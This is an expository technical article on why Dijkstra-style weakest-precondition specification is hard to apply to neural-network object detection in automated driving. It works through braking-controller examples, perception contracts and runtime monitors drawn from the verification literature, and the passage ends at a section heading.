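# Why neural-network perception in automated driving resists weakest-precondition specification

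## What a weakest precondition is and what an object detector does

A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a computer's state before a program runs that guarantees the program will end with a required statement true. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea in the 1970s to prove programs correct and to derive them from a statement of what they should do. In vehicle software, for example, the weakest precondition for braking describes exactly which speeds, distances and other inputs will make the code apply the brakes.

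Automated vehicles also use deep neural networks (DNNs), which are functions built from many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images. No programmer writes the numbers that determine their output. Engineers want the same sort of guarantee for these networks but generally cannot get it. Few authors describe this difficulty in terms of weakest preconditions. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), which outlines how to engineer safe AI systems, uses the term, but it proposes weakest preconditions as a method and does not argue that they are unattainable.

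### Dijkstra's definition

Dijkstra treats a program as a mechanism that starts in an initial state and, if it terminates normally, stops in a final state. A state consists of the values of the program's variables at one moment. The input is part of the initial state and the answer is part of the final state. A *postcondition* is a statement that must be true of the final state, such as "m is the larger of x and y". A *precondition* is a statement about the initial state.

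Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, writes wp(S, R) for the weakest precondition of a program S with respect to a postcondition R. It is true in exactly those initial states from which S is certain to stop with R true. Tony Hoare had earlier worked with preconditions that are only sufficient, and that exclude a wrong result but allow a program that never finishes. Dijkstra's condition is also necessary, and it guarantees termination.

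A condition is weaker the more states satisfy it, as Dijkstra explains in *The characterization of semantics* (1976), which became a chapter of *A Discipline of Programming*. Many preconditions may guarantee a given result, and the weakest is the one satisfied by every initial state that guarantees it. A deterministic program S, one whose initial state fixes its final state, ends with R true exactly when its initial state satisfies wp(S, R).

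Dijkstra defines the meaning of a programming language by giving, for each construct, a rule that turns any postcondition into the matching weakest precondition. Three of these rules are enough for a lot of simple code.

- Assignment: wp("x := E", R) is R with (E) in place of every x.
- Sequence: wp("S1; S2", R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)).
- Conditional: wp("if C then S1 else S2", R) = (C and wp(S1, R)) or (not C and wp(S2, R)).

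The assignment rule works backwards from the postcondition. After x := x + 1, x has the value that x + 1 had before, so whatever must be true of x afterwards must be true of x + 1 beforehand. Course notes from the University of Washington give the example of the postcondition x > 10, for which the weakest precondition is x > 9. The condition x > 50 would also guarantee the result, but it excludes starting values that work. The sequence rule extends this method to a whole program. The weakest precondition of the last statement becomes the postcondition of the statement before it, and so on back to the first statement.

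The conditional rule above, which the Washington notes also give, is for ordinary if-then-else. Dijkstra's version is more general. His "if" contains any number of *guarded commands*, each a statement list preceded by a condition called its guard, and the program may pick any command whose guard is true. The weakest precondition requires that at least one guard is true and that every command whose guard is true establishes R. When the guards are C and "not C", exactly one is true, and this reduces to the rule above.

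As an example, Dijkstra starts from a postcondition and derives a program that sets m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition R is "(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y". Substituting x for m in R gives "(x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y", which simplifies to x ≥ y. So m := x establishes R exactly when x ≥ y, and that condition becomes its guard. The same calculation for m := y gives the guard y ≥ x. For any x and y, at least one guard is true, so the program is complete.

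In *Formalizing Dijkstra*, Harrison later checked the foundations of the 1976 book with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. He described each construct by its possible outcomes from each starting state, then derived the rules for assignment, sequence and the conditional from those descriptions. He found an error in the book's classification of the ways a non-deterministic program can behave, but it does not affect the rules used here.

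### Four lines of vehicle code

In a much simplified emergency brake, v is the car's speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres to the nearest object ahead.

```
stop := v*v / 12
need := stop + v
if d < need then brake := 1
            else brake := 0
```

The variable `stop` is the braking distance at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, v² / (2 × 6). The variable `need` adds the distance the car covers in the one second before the brakes take hold. The postcondition is brake = 1, and the calculation starts at the last line of the program.

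1. The conditional turns "brake = 1" into "(d < need and 1 = 1) or (d ≥ need and 0 = 1)". The second half can never be true, so this is d < need.
2. The assignment to `need` turns that into d < stop + v.
3. The assignment to `stop` turns that into d < v²/12 + v.

The last line is the weakest precondition of the whole program for the result "the car brakes". An engineer can compare it with a requirement such as "the car shall brake when, and only when, the object ahead is nearer than the distance covered in one second plus the braking distance at 6 metres per second squared", and the two match term for term. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the boundary is at about 53 metres.

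Suppose the programmer forgot to add v in the second line. The calculation would end with d < v²/12, and at 20 metres per second the boundary would drop to about 33 metres. The program would then not brake for a stationary car 40 metres ahead, although the requirement is to brake. The engineer can find this error for all speeds at once by comparing two short formulas, without a test drive. The same comparison exposes errors in the other direction. If the first line divided by 6 instead of 12, the car would brake at distances up to about 87 metres, which the "only when" in the requirement forbids. Rueß and Burton note that wrongly executing an emergency stop can itself cause severe harm. A merely sufficient precondition would not expose this second error, since it need not include all the states in which the car brakes.

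Conventional software is not always this easy. In *The characterization of semantics* Dijkstra warns that, except in trivial cases, writing out wp(S, R) will exceed "the size of our sheet of paper, our patience or our (analytical) ingenuity". Loops are one reason, because their weakest precondition covers every number of repetitions after which the loop might stop. The usual proof needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass, and Dijkstra says that finding one takes invention. His remedy for long formulas is to choose a simpler condition P and prove that P implies wp(S, R), often without writing out wp(S, R). This still gives a guarantee for every state in which P is true, and P can be as short as the engineer likes, provided the proof succeeds.

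Another limit of the brake example is that its formula is a condition on d, a number in memory, and does not guarantee that an object is really d metres ahead. Whether d matches the actual distance depends on the sensing component that supplied it.

### From pixels to boxes

In many automated vehicles, the perception component relies on an object detector, which takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Designs differ, and this section describes a common one.

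The detector's input is an image, stored as three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels therefore gives the detector about 6.2 million input numbers, compared with two for the brake program.

The first layer of the network multiplies the pixel values in each small patch of the image by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer uses the same weights for every patch. The next layer does the same to the results of the first, and this repeats through dozens of layers, so a number computed late in the network depends on a large part of the image. The network may have tens of millions of weights.

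The network computes candidate boxes from these late numbers. At each of several thousand positions in the image, it produces four numbers that define a rectangle, plus a score for each class on a list that the developers fix before training. This fixed list can lead to errors on the road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which many datasets do not contain. A detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

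Most candidates are worthless, and several often surround the same object. A short piece of ordinary code therefore drops every candidate with a score below some threshold and then removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, then repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains until it has gone through them all. The boxes it keeps are the detector's output. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose two "pedestrian" boxes of 100 by 100 pixels have scores of 0.92 and 0.81, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the code deletes the box that scored 0.81, which is correct if both boxes surround the same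 person but a mistake if they surround two people walking close together.

Seen from outside, the detector is a function from millions of numbers to a list of boxes, and training has to select it from all the possible functions. For the related task of assigning a class to every pixel, Abrecht and colleagues remark that there are too many possible functions to comprehend or to analyse exhaustively.

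### How training sets the weights

Training starts with images on which people have drawn the correct boxes and named the object in each. These labels stand in for the *ground truth*, what was actually in the scene. The training program runs the network on some of the images and computes a *loss*, a single number that grows with the disagreement between the network's output and the labels. It then calculates which way a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this over the whole set of images many times. Afterwards the developers usually freeze the weights, and the detector that goes into the car is a fixed, deterministic function.

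Rueß and Burton describe the procedure as a heuristic search and list what can go wrong. The search may settle on weights that are better than all their near neighbours but far from the best. The trained network's output may differ from some of the labels it was trained on. A slight change to an input may produce a completely different output. They also say that data specify the behaviour of such a component, with the labelled examples as points through which the intended function should pass. This specification is partial, because it fixes the right answer only for the images in the collection.

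Standard loss functions also weight every example equally, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, whereas safety risk depends on how severe the harm would be and how often the situation arises. Developers can correct for this by giving dangerous cases more weight or adding more of them to the training data, but they have to decide which cases are dangerous.

### Between camera and controller

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) divides an automated driving system into components that perceive the environment and the vehicle's own state, plan actions, and control the vehicle to carry them out. The detector is part of perception. Here, *controller* means planning and control together, the software that turns perception's output into braking, steering and acceleration. Between the detector and the controller, other software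 typically converts boxes in the image into positions in metres, follows objects from one frame to the next, and combines the camera with other sensors. For emergency braking, Rueß and Burton assume that the controller receives the positions, bounding boxes and motion vectors of surrounding objects. The variable d in the brake program would come from such a list. If the detector misses a pedestrian, d is the distance to something farther away, and the program can satisfy its requirement while the car fails to stop.

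Two international standards divide the safety work on such a system. ISO 26262 is for hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction, whether a component breaks or somebody made a mistake in the design or the code, and among its prescriptions are methods for reviewing software. ISO 21448 is for hazards that arise without any such fault, because the function as designed is not good enough for some situation on the road. (A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.)

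A missed pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the standard's chain of cause and effect with an example in which someone has placed a pattern in the scene that disturbs the network, the network fails to recognise a stop sign, and the car may drive on. The weakness lies in the function that training produced. No part has failed, and the code may contain no mistakes.

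### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

"Specifying the network" can mean three different things. The first is writing the specification, which states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs without reference to a particular network. The second is computing the precondition, which means working out which inputs lead a finished network to an output that satisfies a given postcondition. The third is checking the network by reading it, as a reviewer reads code, and judging from its structure and weights whether it will do what it should.

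The distinction is unnecessary for the brake program, because an engineer can do all of this on one sheet of paper. Nothing in the theory excludes neural networks, and an engineer can do the same for a very small one. For example, the formula m := y + ReLU(x − y) is a network with a single non-linear unit, and it computes the larger of x and y. If x is greater than y, the unit outputs x − y and the sum is x; otherwise the unit outputs zero and the sum is y. The ReLU is a conditional, so Dijkstra's rules apply to it unchanged. With his postcondition for the maximum, they give a weakest precondition that is true of every input.

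For an object detector, writing the specification, computing the precondition and understanding the result are separate problems. Unlike the maximum of two numbers, a pedestrian has no definition in terms of the program's inputs, which here are pixels. This makes the specification hard to write even for a tiny network. Computing a precondition for tens of millions of weights would be difficult even with a perfect specification, and the resulting formula might be too complex for anyone to read. A claim that any one of these tasks is impossible therefore needs its own evidence.

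A weakest precondition is a function of a program and a postcondition, and the person who asks for it has to supply both. In *The characterization of semantics*, Dijkstra expects a design to start from the postcondition. Suppose an engineer chooses, for a detector, the postcondition "the output contains a pedestrian box with a score above 0.5 in the left half of the image". The weakest precondition is then well defined as the *preimage* of that postcondition, the set of all images for which the detector returns such a box. The set includes pictures of pedestrians and pictures in which the network detects a signpost as a person, but it leaves out pictures in which the network misses the pedestrian. It therefore describes what the detector does without distinguishing correct detections from mistakes.

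The same was true of the faulty brake program. The formula d < v²/12 was the correct weakest precondition of the incorrect code, and the error was found only because there was a requirement to compare the formula with. Somebody has to provide an equivalent requirement for the detector. Rueß and Burton propose to get part of it from the controller by computing the controller's weakest precondition for a safe outcome and using that as the postcondition that perception must satisfy.

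## What the vehicle's controller requires of perception

The controller of an automated vehicle is usually ordinary software, so an engineer can apply Dijkstra's backward calculation to it without looking inside the detector. Rueß and Burton use this to derive a specification for perception. They start from a set S of safe states of the car and its surroundings, for example all states in which the car keeps a minimum distance from other road users. The controller's job is to leave the world in S, so "the state is in S" is its postcondition. Its weakest precondition, wp(controller)(S), describes the reports from perception on which the controller acts safely, and this becomes the postcondition for perception:

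for every x in S, perception(x) must lie in wp(controller)(S).

Rueß and Burton state that keeping perception's reports within wp(controller)(S) is sufficient for the safety of the whole loop. If the car is in a safe state and perception delivers such a report, the controller's action leads to another safe state, and the same argument applies to the next cycle. "Controller" here has to include the effect of its commands on the world, so the calculation needs a model of how the car moves.

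Someone also has to supply the set S, which Rueß and Burton want to contain only states that engineers know to be safe, even if it omits other safe states. They admit that very little is known yet about how to construct such sets systematically. The sets are usually non-linear and depend on the context, as with the limits that tyre friction puts on simultaneous braking and steering.

### A braking controller at 15 metres per second

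Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Let D be the true distance to the obstacle and r the distance that perception reports. The brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the camera takes a frame, and in that time the car covers 7.5 metres. It then decelerates at 6 metres per second squared and needs another 18.75 metres to stop, for a total of 26.25 metres. If D were exactly 26.25 metres, the car would come to rest touching the obstacle, so the state is safe only if D > 26.25.

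The camera takes 10 frames a second, and the car travels 1.5 metres between frames. The controller brakes to a standstill if the reported distance is at most 30 metres, and otherwise drives on until the next frame:

```
if r <= 30 then brake to a standstill
           else D := D - 1.5
```

The postcondition is that the car has stopped short of the obstacle or can still do so from the next frame.

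1. If the car brakes now, it stops in time exactly when D > 26.25.
2. If it drives on, it needs D − 1.5 > 26.25, which is D > 27.75.
3. The conditional rule combines the two into "(r ≤ 30 and D > 26.25) or (r > 30 and D > 27.75)".

The frame begins in a safe state, so D > 26.25 is already true. Perception must then ensure only that r is at most 30 metres whenever D is at most 27.75 metres.

At a true distance of 27.75 metres, perception may therefore overestimate by 2.25 metres. The tolerance grows as the car gets closer, reaching 3.5 metres at a true distance of 26.5 metres. The stretch from 26.25 to 27.75 metres is exactly as long as the distance the car travels between frames, so one frame falls within it. An accurate detector would trigger the brakes a frame or two earlier, at a true distance just under 30 metres, but the requirement does not depend on that. If the car is still moving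 at full speed when the frame arrives and the detector misses the obstacle in it, the car will hit the obstacle.

Underestimates do not violate this postcondition. A detector that reported 5 metres in every frame would satisfy it, but would keep the car from driving anywhere. Applying the same method to a second postcondition, such as "the car does not brake when the obstacle is more than 60 metres away", gives a second requirement that r must exceed 30 metres whenever D exceeds 60.

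Rueß and Burton also apply the calculation to systems in which perception and controller interact a small number of times, by unrolling the interactions into a sequence. For two frames of the brake example, if D starts between 27.75 and 29.25 metres, at least one of the two reports must be at most 30 metres. The detector may miss the obstacle in one frame but not in both, which is more lenient than requiring a correct report every time.

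The derived condition can also expose a fault in the controller. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 35.6 metres to stop, and the requirement becomes "whenever D is at most 37.1 metres, r must be at most 30 metres". Perception would have to underestimate the distance by 7 metres for the car to be safe. No developer should train a detector to do that, so the sensible remedy is to raise the controller's braking threshold.

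One purpose of the derivation is to let separate teams develop perception and control. Rueß and Burton therefore give a condition under which engineers can replace the controller with a new version, controller', and keep the existing analysis of perception. They print it as wp(controller')(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S), but the inclusion has to be reversed, as the brake example shows. A new controller that brakes only when r is at most 28 metres accepts fewer reports than the old one, so it meets the printed condition. But perception that satisfied the old requirement may report 29 metres when the true distance is 27. The new controller then drives on where the old one would have braked, and at the next frame the obstacle is 25.5 metres away. Even if the car brakes then, it hits the obstacle at about 3 metres per second.

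The old analysis remains valid if every report that was good enough for the old controller is also good enough for the new one, that is, if wp(controller)(S) ⊆ wp(controller')(S). A controller that brakes at 32 metres satisfies this condition but brakes unnecessarily more often. Rueß and Burton's formula for verifying the whole loop, wp(perception)(wp(controller)(S)) ⊆ S, has its inclusion reversed in the same way. The constraint on perception that they draw from it is still correct, and is the one given at the start of this section.

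### Where the calculation stops

For a conventional program, the engineer would now work backwards and replace r with the previous component's formula. Here that component is the detector and the code that turns its boxes into distances. If h(image) is the distance they compute from an image, the substitution gives "whenever D is at most 27.75, h(image) must be at most 30". This condition still depends on D, which is a fact about the road and not a variable of the image. Rueß and Burton point out in a footnote that the precondition is in the language of environment inputs, while the postcondition is in the language of the models that perception builds.

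Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write out the whole loop, and their notation makes the missing piece visible. Let x be the true state of the vehicle and e the environmental conditions, such as lighting and road surface. The camera produces an image s(x, e), perception computes an estimate h(s(x, e)), the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics f give the next state:

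next x = f(x, g(h(s(x, e)))).

The brake calculation went backwards through f and g. The function h is a huge program, consisting of the trained network and its surrounding code. No such program exists for s, which would have to give the image that the camera records for every arrangement of the world. Hsieh and colleagues note that in a real system engineers may not know all the environmental parameters or how these affect the image, and conclude that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically about s".

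Some researchers have written a version of s for small artificial worlds. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds a road scene from triangles and computes the exact image an idealised camera would record from each position. The method can then follow a set of positions through the camera, network and controller. The largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges, and the analysis took about an hour. Such a proof holds only for the modelled scene and camera, not for a street in the rain, and no definition of an obstacle in terms of pixels is available to replace D.

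The derivation does provide a relation between the true value and the reported one. An engineer can test this relation wherever someone has measured D independently, for example on a test track or in a simulator.

### Weakest assumptions on the network's output

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automated a calculation of this type for an aircraft on a taxiway. They compute a *weakest assumption*, a condition on whole sequences of network outputs. It is weakest in much the same sense as Dijkstra's precondition, because a perception component keeps the system safe if and only if its output sequences satisfy the assumption.

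TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, takes a picture of the taxiway and returns the plane's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to that line in degrees. A controller uses these two values to steer the plane. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues model only the controller and the plane's movement, leaving out the network and the camera. They let the network's output take any value at any time. To keep the model finite, they divide the plane's position and heading into ranges. The coarsest version has three ranges for position (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line) and three for heading (with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees), so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller can command the plane to go straight, turn left or turn right.

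The researchers first checked that the system is safe when every network output is correct, because any failure in that case would come from the controller or the model of the plane. A program then searched backwards from the failures. It marked the states in which the plane has left the taxiway or turned too far, then the states from which no choice of network output can prevent such a failure. The resulting assumption about the network forbids the outputs that lead into marked states and allows all others.

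They also derived rules for single images. For example, when the plane is in the right-hand range and pointing right, three of the nine outputs are acceptable: the correct one and two errors, "on the right and roughly straight" and "in the centre and pointing right". The controller turns left for all three, so these two errors are harmless, though an ordinary accuracy test would count them as mistakes. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using such rules to work out requirements for the network, and they suggest using them in training and testing as well.

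The calculation does not include the network, so the amount of computation depends on the number of possible outputs rather than the number of weights. In the coarsest version, the model of controller and plane had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 ranges for position, and therefore 303 possible outputs, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. The computation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

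Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they propose monitoring the network's outputs during operation instead. The plane's true position is unknown during operation, so they computed a second assumption that refers only to the outputs. It is stricter than the first, and the system aborts if the outputs violate it. Using a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a model is to reach given states, they confirmed that the modelled plane never breaks either safety rule with the monitor in place. They point out that for some systems no assumption about the outputs alone can guarantee safety.

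To estimate how often the monitor would intervene, they then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from the industrial partner and used the error frequencies as probabilities. In their published model, the network misclassifies a plane in the left-hand range as being in the centre with probability 0.681. For both versions of the network they examined, the probability of an abort approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. They used the images only for this estimate. The safety guarantee depends instead on whether the model of the plane is right.

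A monitor can detect false outputs without access to the truth because the model fixes the plane's starting position and the effect of each command. The commands given so far therefore determine where the plane must be. The seven states of the coarsest assumption match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled plane can reach without an error. The monitor in effect performs dead reckoning, and it aborts when an output would lead to a dangerous command at the position it has calculated.

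This does not transfer easily to obstacles on a road, because their positions do not follow from the car's own commands. In the brake example, suppose a monitor receives only r, and the obstacle may be at any distance above 26.25 metres when the first frame arrives. A first report of more than 30 metres might then cause the collision. The weakest assumption on r alone is that the first report is at most 30 metres, which makes the car brake immediately at any distance from the obstacle. A useful monitor for missed pedestrians needs another source of information about them.

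### Abstractions and contracts that relate truth to estimate

The aircraft calculation allows for any network output. Hsieh and colleagues instead use data to describe what a particular network tends to output. They replace the camera and network with a simple function M, which maps the true state to a set of possible estimates, and prove that the vehicle is safe with M. Then they measure how often the network's actual estimate falls inside the set.

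The main example is a car that keeps to its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in an image of 512 by 256 pixels, and further code uses them to compute the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. A short formula converts these two numbers into a steering angle.

To construct M, Hsieh and colleagues divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells, in one version 0.3 metres by 3 degrees. For each cell they fit a linear relation between the true values and LaneNet's estimates, which gives the centre of the set and accounts for any systematic bias. They then use an optimisation program to search for the estimate closest to this centre that would make the controller violate the safety property. They choose a radius just short of that point, so every estimate inside the set is safe by construction.

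For a given true state, the set of all safe estimates is in effect the weakest precondition of the controller and dynamics, though Hsieh and colleagues do not use the term. They use a disc around the centre, which is a smaller set that is simpler to describe. Dijkstra's remedy for long formulas was likewise to use a shorter condition that is still sufficient. Hsieh and colleagues also wrote M as a contract in C and used a program-checking tool to verify it together with the controller's code and a model of the car.

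The data came from a simulator and included at least 300 images for each cell, taken on straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The share of LaneNet's estimates that fell inside the safe disc, called precision in this study, exceeded 90 per cent in several cells of the finest grid. Precision was higher in tests on two-lane roads only. A second case study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of corn and tobacco, showed the same pattern.

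Precision was poor in some of the safest states, such as when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. This is because the property chosen for the proof is that the tracking error never increases from one step to the next. When the error is almost zero, nearly any wrong estimate increases it, so the safe disc shrinks to nothing even though the car is in no danger. An estimate outside the disc therefore does not imply an accident, and low precision may reflect the choice of property more than the quality of the network.

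A later version by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), adds a statistical result. For parts of the state space, the precision is over 90 per cent with a probability of at least 0.9, for images drawn from the simulator according to a chosen distribution. The 2021 paper warns against reading precision as the probability that the vehicle is safe, since nobody has shown how that distribution relates to real driving. Up to one estimate in ten may also lie outside the set for which the proof holds, which is a lot for a system that produces ten estimates a second.

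*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) allows sets with more complicated shapes. A *perception contract* is a logical formula that is true of a pair, made up of a true state and an estimate, only if the controller, acting on the estimate, preserves an invariant that proves the system safe. The brake requirement has this form, since it allows every pair (D, r) except those with D ≤ 27.75 and r > 30.

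The search for a contract starts with a finite set of images, each with a known true value that is paired with the network's estimate. A learning program generates a formula that includes all these pairs. A verification program then checks whether every pair the formula allows, including pairs absent from the data, preserves the invariant. If one does not, the verification program returns it as a counterexample, and the learning program generates a new formula.

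Astorga and colleagues prove that a system is safe if its environment behaves in a way their model covers and its perception meets the contract. They can test whether perception meets the contract but cannot prove it, because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true state. They synthesised contracts for LaneNet on an electric vehicle and for a farm robot's network, and report that the contracts also fitted images from later runs of both vehicles with high precision.

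What the controller requires of perception also depends on the invariant chosen for the safety proof. Astorga and colleagues observe that the requirement to stay within the lane permits larger perception errors when the car is in the middle and smaller ones near the edge. For the same kind of task, Hsieh and colleagues require that the car's tracking error never increase, which permits almost no perception error in the middle. Two reasonable invariants can therefore give opposite answers about how much perception error is tolerable at the same position on the road, so neither result describes LaneNet alone.

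Testing against a contract can reveal bad estimates that watching whether the car stays in its lane would miss. On a dry road, a car may recover from a bad estimate that would have taken it out of the lane at a higher speed or on a wet surface. The contract covers those other conditions, so the estimate counts as a violation even though the car stayed in its lane.

Mitra and colleagues stress that tools for verifying neural networks cannot prove perception contracts, because the contracts do not relate a network's input to its output. Checking a contract also requires the true state, which limits its use while the vehicle is driving. One response, in Sun, Yang and Mitra's *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2024), is to start from the estimate and construct a set that contains the true value with high probability. In the brake example, an inverse contract might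 give the range of plausible true distances when perception reports 32 metres, and a cautious controller would brake if that range included any distance of 27.75 metres or less.

Dreossi and colleagues, whose work is also in the survey, use the controller's requirement to look for failures. They compute the situations in which a wrong output from perception could turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one, then search only those situations for images that mislead the network. This worked for driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, far more than TaxiNet has. The search can find counterexamples, but finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

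Researchers have since applied contracts to harder systems. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, extended them from lane keeping, whose state is described by three numbers, to two flight control systems whose states need 6 and 12. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, generalised the contracts of both Hsieh and Astorga to prove that a system settles into its intended course, and used them to find the environmental conditions in which it does so. Such a search can start with a wide range of lighting, for example, and narrow it until the contract both fits the network's estimates and guarantees safety. The result depends on how well the collected images represent those conditions, so Mitra and colleagues regard the assurances as valid only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain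 (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. They add that labelled images are cheap to produce in simulation but expensive to collect on real roads.

### Driving networks that output commands

All these methods require perception to pass an estimate such as r to the controller. An end-to-end driving network may have no such estimate, because it is trained as a whole to compute steering or braking commands directly from camera images. Rueß and Burton assume that perception and control are separate, and they mention an experimental end-to-end system from Nvidia as an exception.

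A condition on the output still exists if one network replaces both the detector and the controller in the brake example. Let its output b be 1 for full braking and 0 for driving on. Only the car's movement comes after the network, so the same calculation gives "whenever D is at most 27.75 metres, b must be 1". This condition is easier to derive but less useful. The network reports no distance, so there is no longer a tolerance of 2.25 metres. An engineer who finds a violation cannot tell from the output whether the network overlooked the obstacle or detected it and failed to brake. The condition is also still stated in terms of D rather than the image, so it still does not specify which images require braking.

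Some designs fall between these two. Developers can train a perception network and a planning network together and still have the first pass a list of objects to the second. The object list is then still the interface, but wp(controller)(S) has to be derived from trained weights instead of code. For controllers that learn, Rueß and Burton suggest synthesising a sufficiently strong precondition by combining machine learning with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component's proof relies on stated assumptions about the other. If the planning network also receives internal values from the perception network, a condition on the object list is no longer enough, because two scenes with identical lists can lead to different commands. If the perception network produces the list only for a display, a condition on the list does not constrain the car's braking.

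In their 2025 survey, Mitra and colleagues take as their standard case a design in which a network estimates the state and a separate controller reads the estimate. They liken this design to the adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping systems already in use. They also report proofs for networks that combine perception and control, but on a smaller scale. One method, for landing aircraft, includes a geometric model of the camera and, according to Hsieh and colleagues, uses images of 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels. Another tool verified end-to-end controllers for simulated racing cars with laser sensors, but nobody had scaled it up to the convolutional networks that usually process camera images. A different approach trains a second network to generate plausible images from the true state and feeds them to the controller network. Existing tools can analyse the combined network, which maps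 states to commands, but the guarantee covers only the images that the second network can generate.

Retraining a combined network is a further difficulty because it may change perception and control at once, leaving developers no unchanged part whose analysis they can reuse. Mitra and colleagues list the transfer of proofs between successive versions of a network as an open question, for separated systems as well.

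Engineers can also put a conventional safety check behind an end-to-end network. Rueß and Burton describe an architecture in which a monitor examines each proposed action and switches to a simpler, safe controller if the action would be dangerous. In their view, this effectively removes the AI component from the safety-critical path. But the monitor still needs the positions of obstacles as input. Mitra and colleagues write that methods that block unsafe actions typically assume direct access to the state of the environment. They describe one that works from camera images, but it assumes an object detector that locates every safety-relevant object to within a fixed distance. In the brake example, the monitor would compare the network's command with its own estimate of D, which would have to satisfy a requirement like the one on r.

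## Why it is hard to state the input condition in pixels

To turn the controller's requirement on D into a condition on the detector's input, an engineer would have to restate it as a formula over pixels. This is hard even for a simpler requirement, such as "if the image shows a pedestrian, report one". Reporting a pedestrian is easy to formalise as a condition on the detector's list of boxes, but "the image shows a pedestrian" needs a formula that is true of exactly those images that show one.

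A 1920 by 1080 colour image has 6,220,800 values. If each is a whole number from 0 to 255, there are 256 to the power 6,220,800 possible images, or about 10 to the power 15 million. That is too many to inspect one at a time, but their number alone does not make it impossible to write a formula. The short condition "the first value is at least 128" holds for half of them. The weakest precondition of the brake program likewise covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance.

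Nobody knows a short formula in pixels that picks out the images showing a pedestrian and that an engineer could write without looking at the images first. A formula does exist in a trivial sense. The number of possible images is finite, so if each one either shows a pedestrian or does not, a list of those that do would pick out the right set. But someone would have to judge every image to write the list, and no computer could store it. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) note in *CAMUS* that no exact description exists of what a pedestrian looks like, let alone one that allows for weather, light and camera angle. They expect any handmade description to be tedious to build and still incomplete.

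The same difficulty arises for things simpler than people. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025), which presents a method for testing networks against written requirements, considers the condition that another vehicle is in the same lane. A pixel formula for this condition would have to cover solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, curved lanes, different road surfaces and every type and colour of vehicle.

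### A formula for pedestrians would be a detector

To express in pixels the requirement that a car slow down as soon as a stop sign appears ahead, a formula would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give this example in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* and argue that if engineers could write such a formula, they could program a detector directly from it and would not need machine learning. Girard-Satabin and colleagues make the same argument about pedestrians. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), who propose a safety monitor in *Certified Control*, say that engineers use machine learning for perception because they have no succinct statement of which output belongs to which input.

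If a computer can evaluate a pixel formula for the input condition in reasonable time, that formula can serve as a detector. A program would insert an image's pixel values and compute "true" or "false". Writing the specification is therefore at least as hard as solving the recognition problem by hand.

In conventional software, a specification is often much easier to write than a program that meets it. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives sorting as an example of a task a network might have to do. The specification of sorting is that the output contains the same numbers as the input in ascending order, which does not describe how to sort them. Similarly, an image could be defined as showing a pedestrian if the camera would record that image from some possible scene with a visible pedestrian. This definition is not a detector, because checking it would mean searching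 through all possible scenes. But even stating it formally requires formulas for the camera and for what a scene may contain, and researchers have these only for small artificial worlds.

Xie and colleagues also go a little too far in concluding that an exact formula would make machine learning unnecessary. Such a formula might take an hour to evaluate, while a car needs an answer within a fraction of a second. In that case, engineers could train a fast network and use the formula to check it. The argument also applies only to formulas that are true of all pedestrian images and no others. A formula that covers only some pedestrian images does not have to solve the whole recognition problem.

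### One image can come from different scenes

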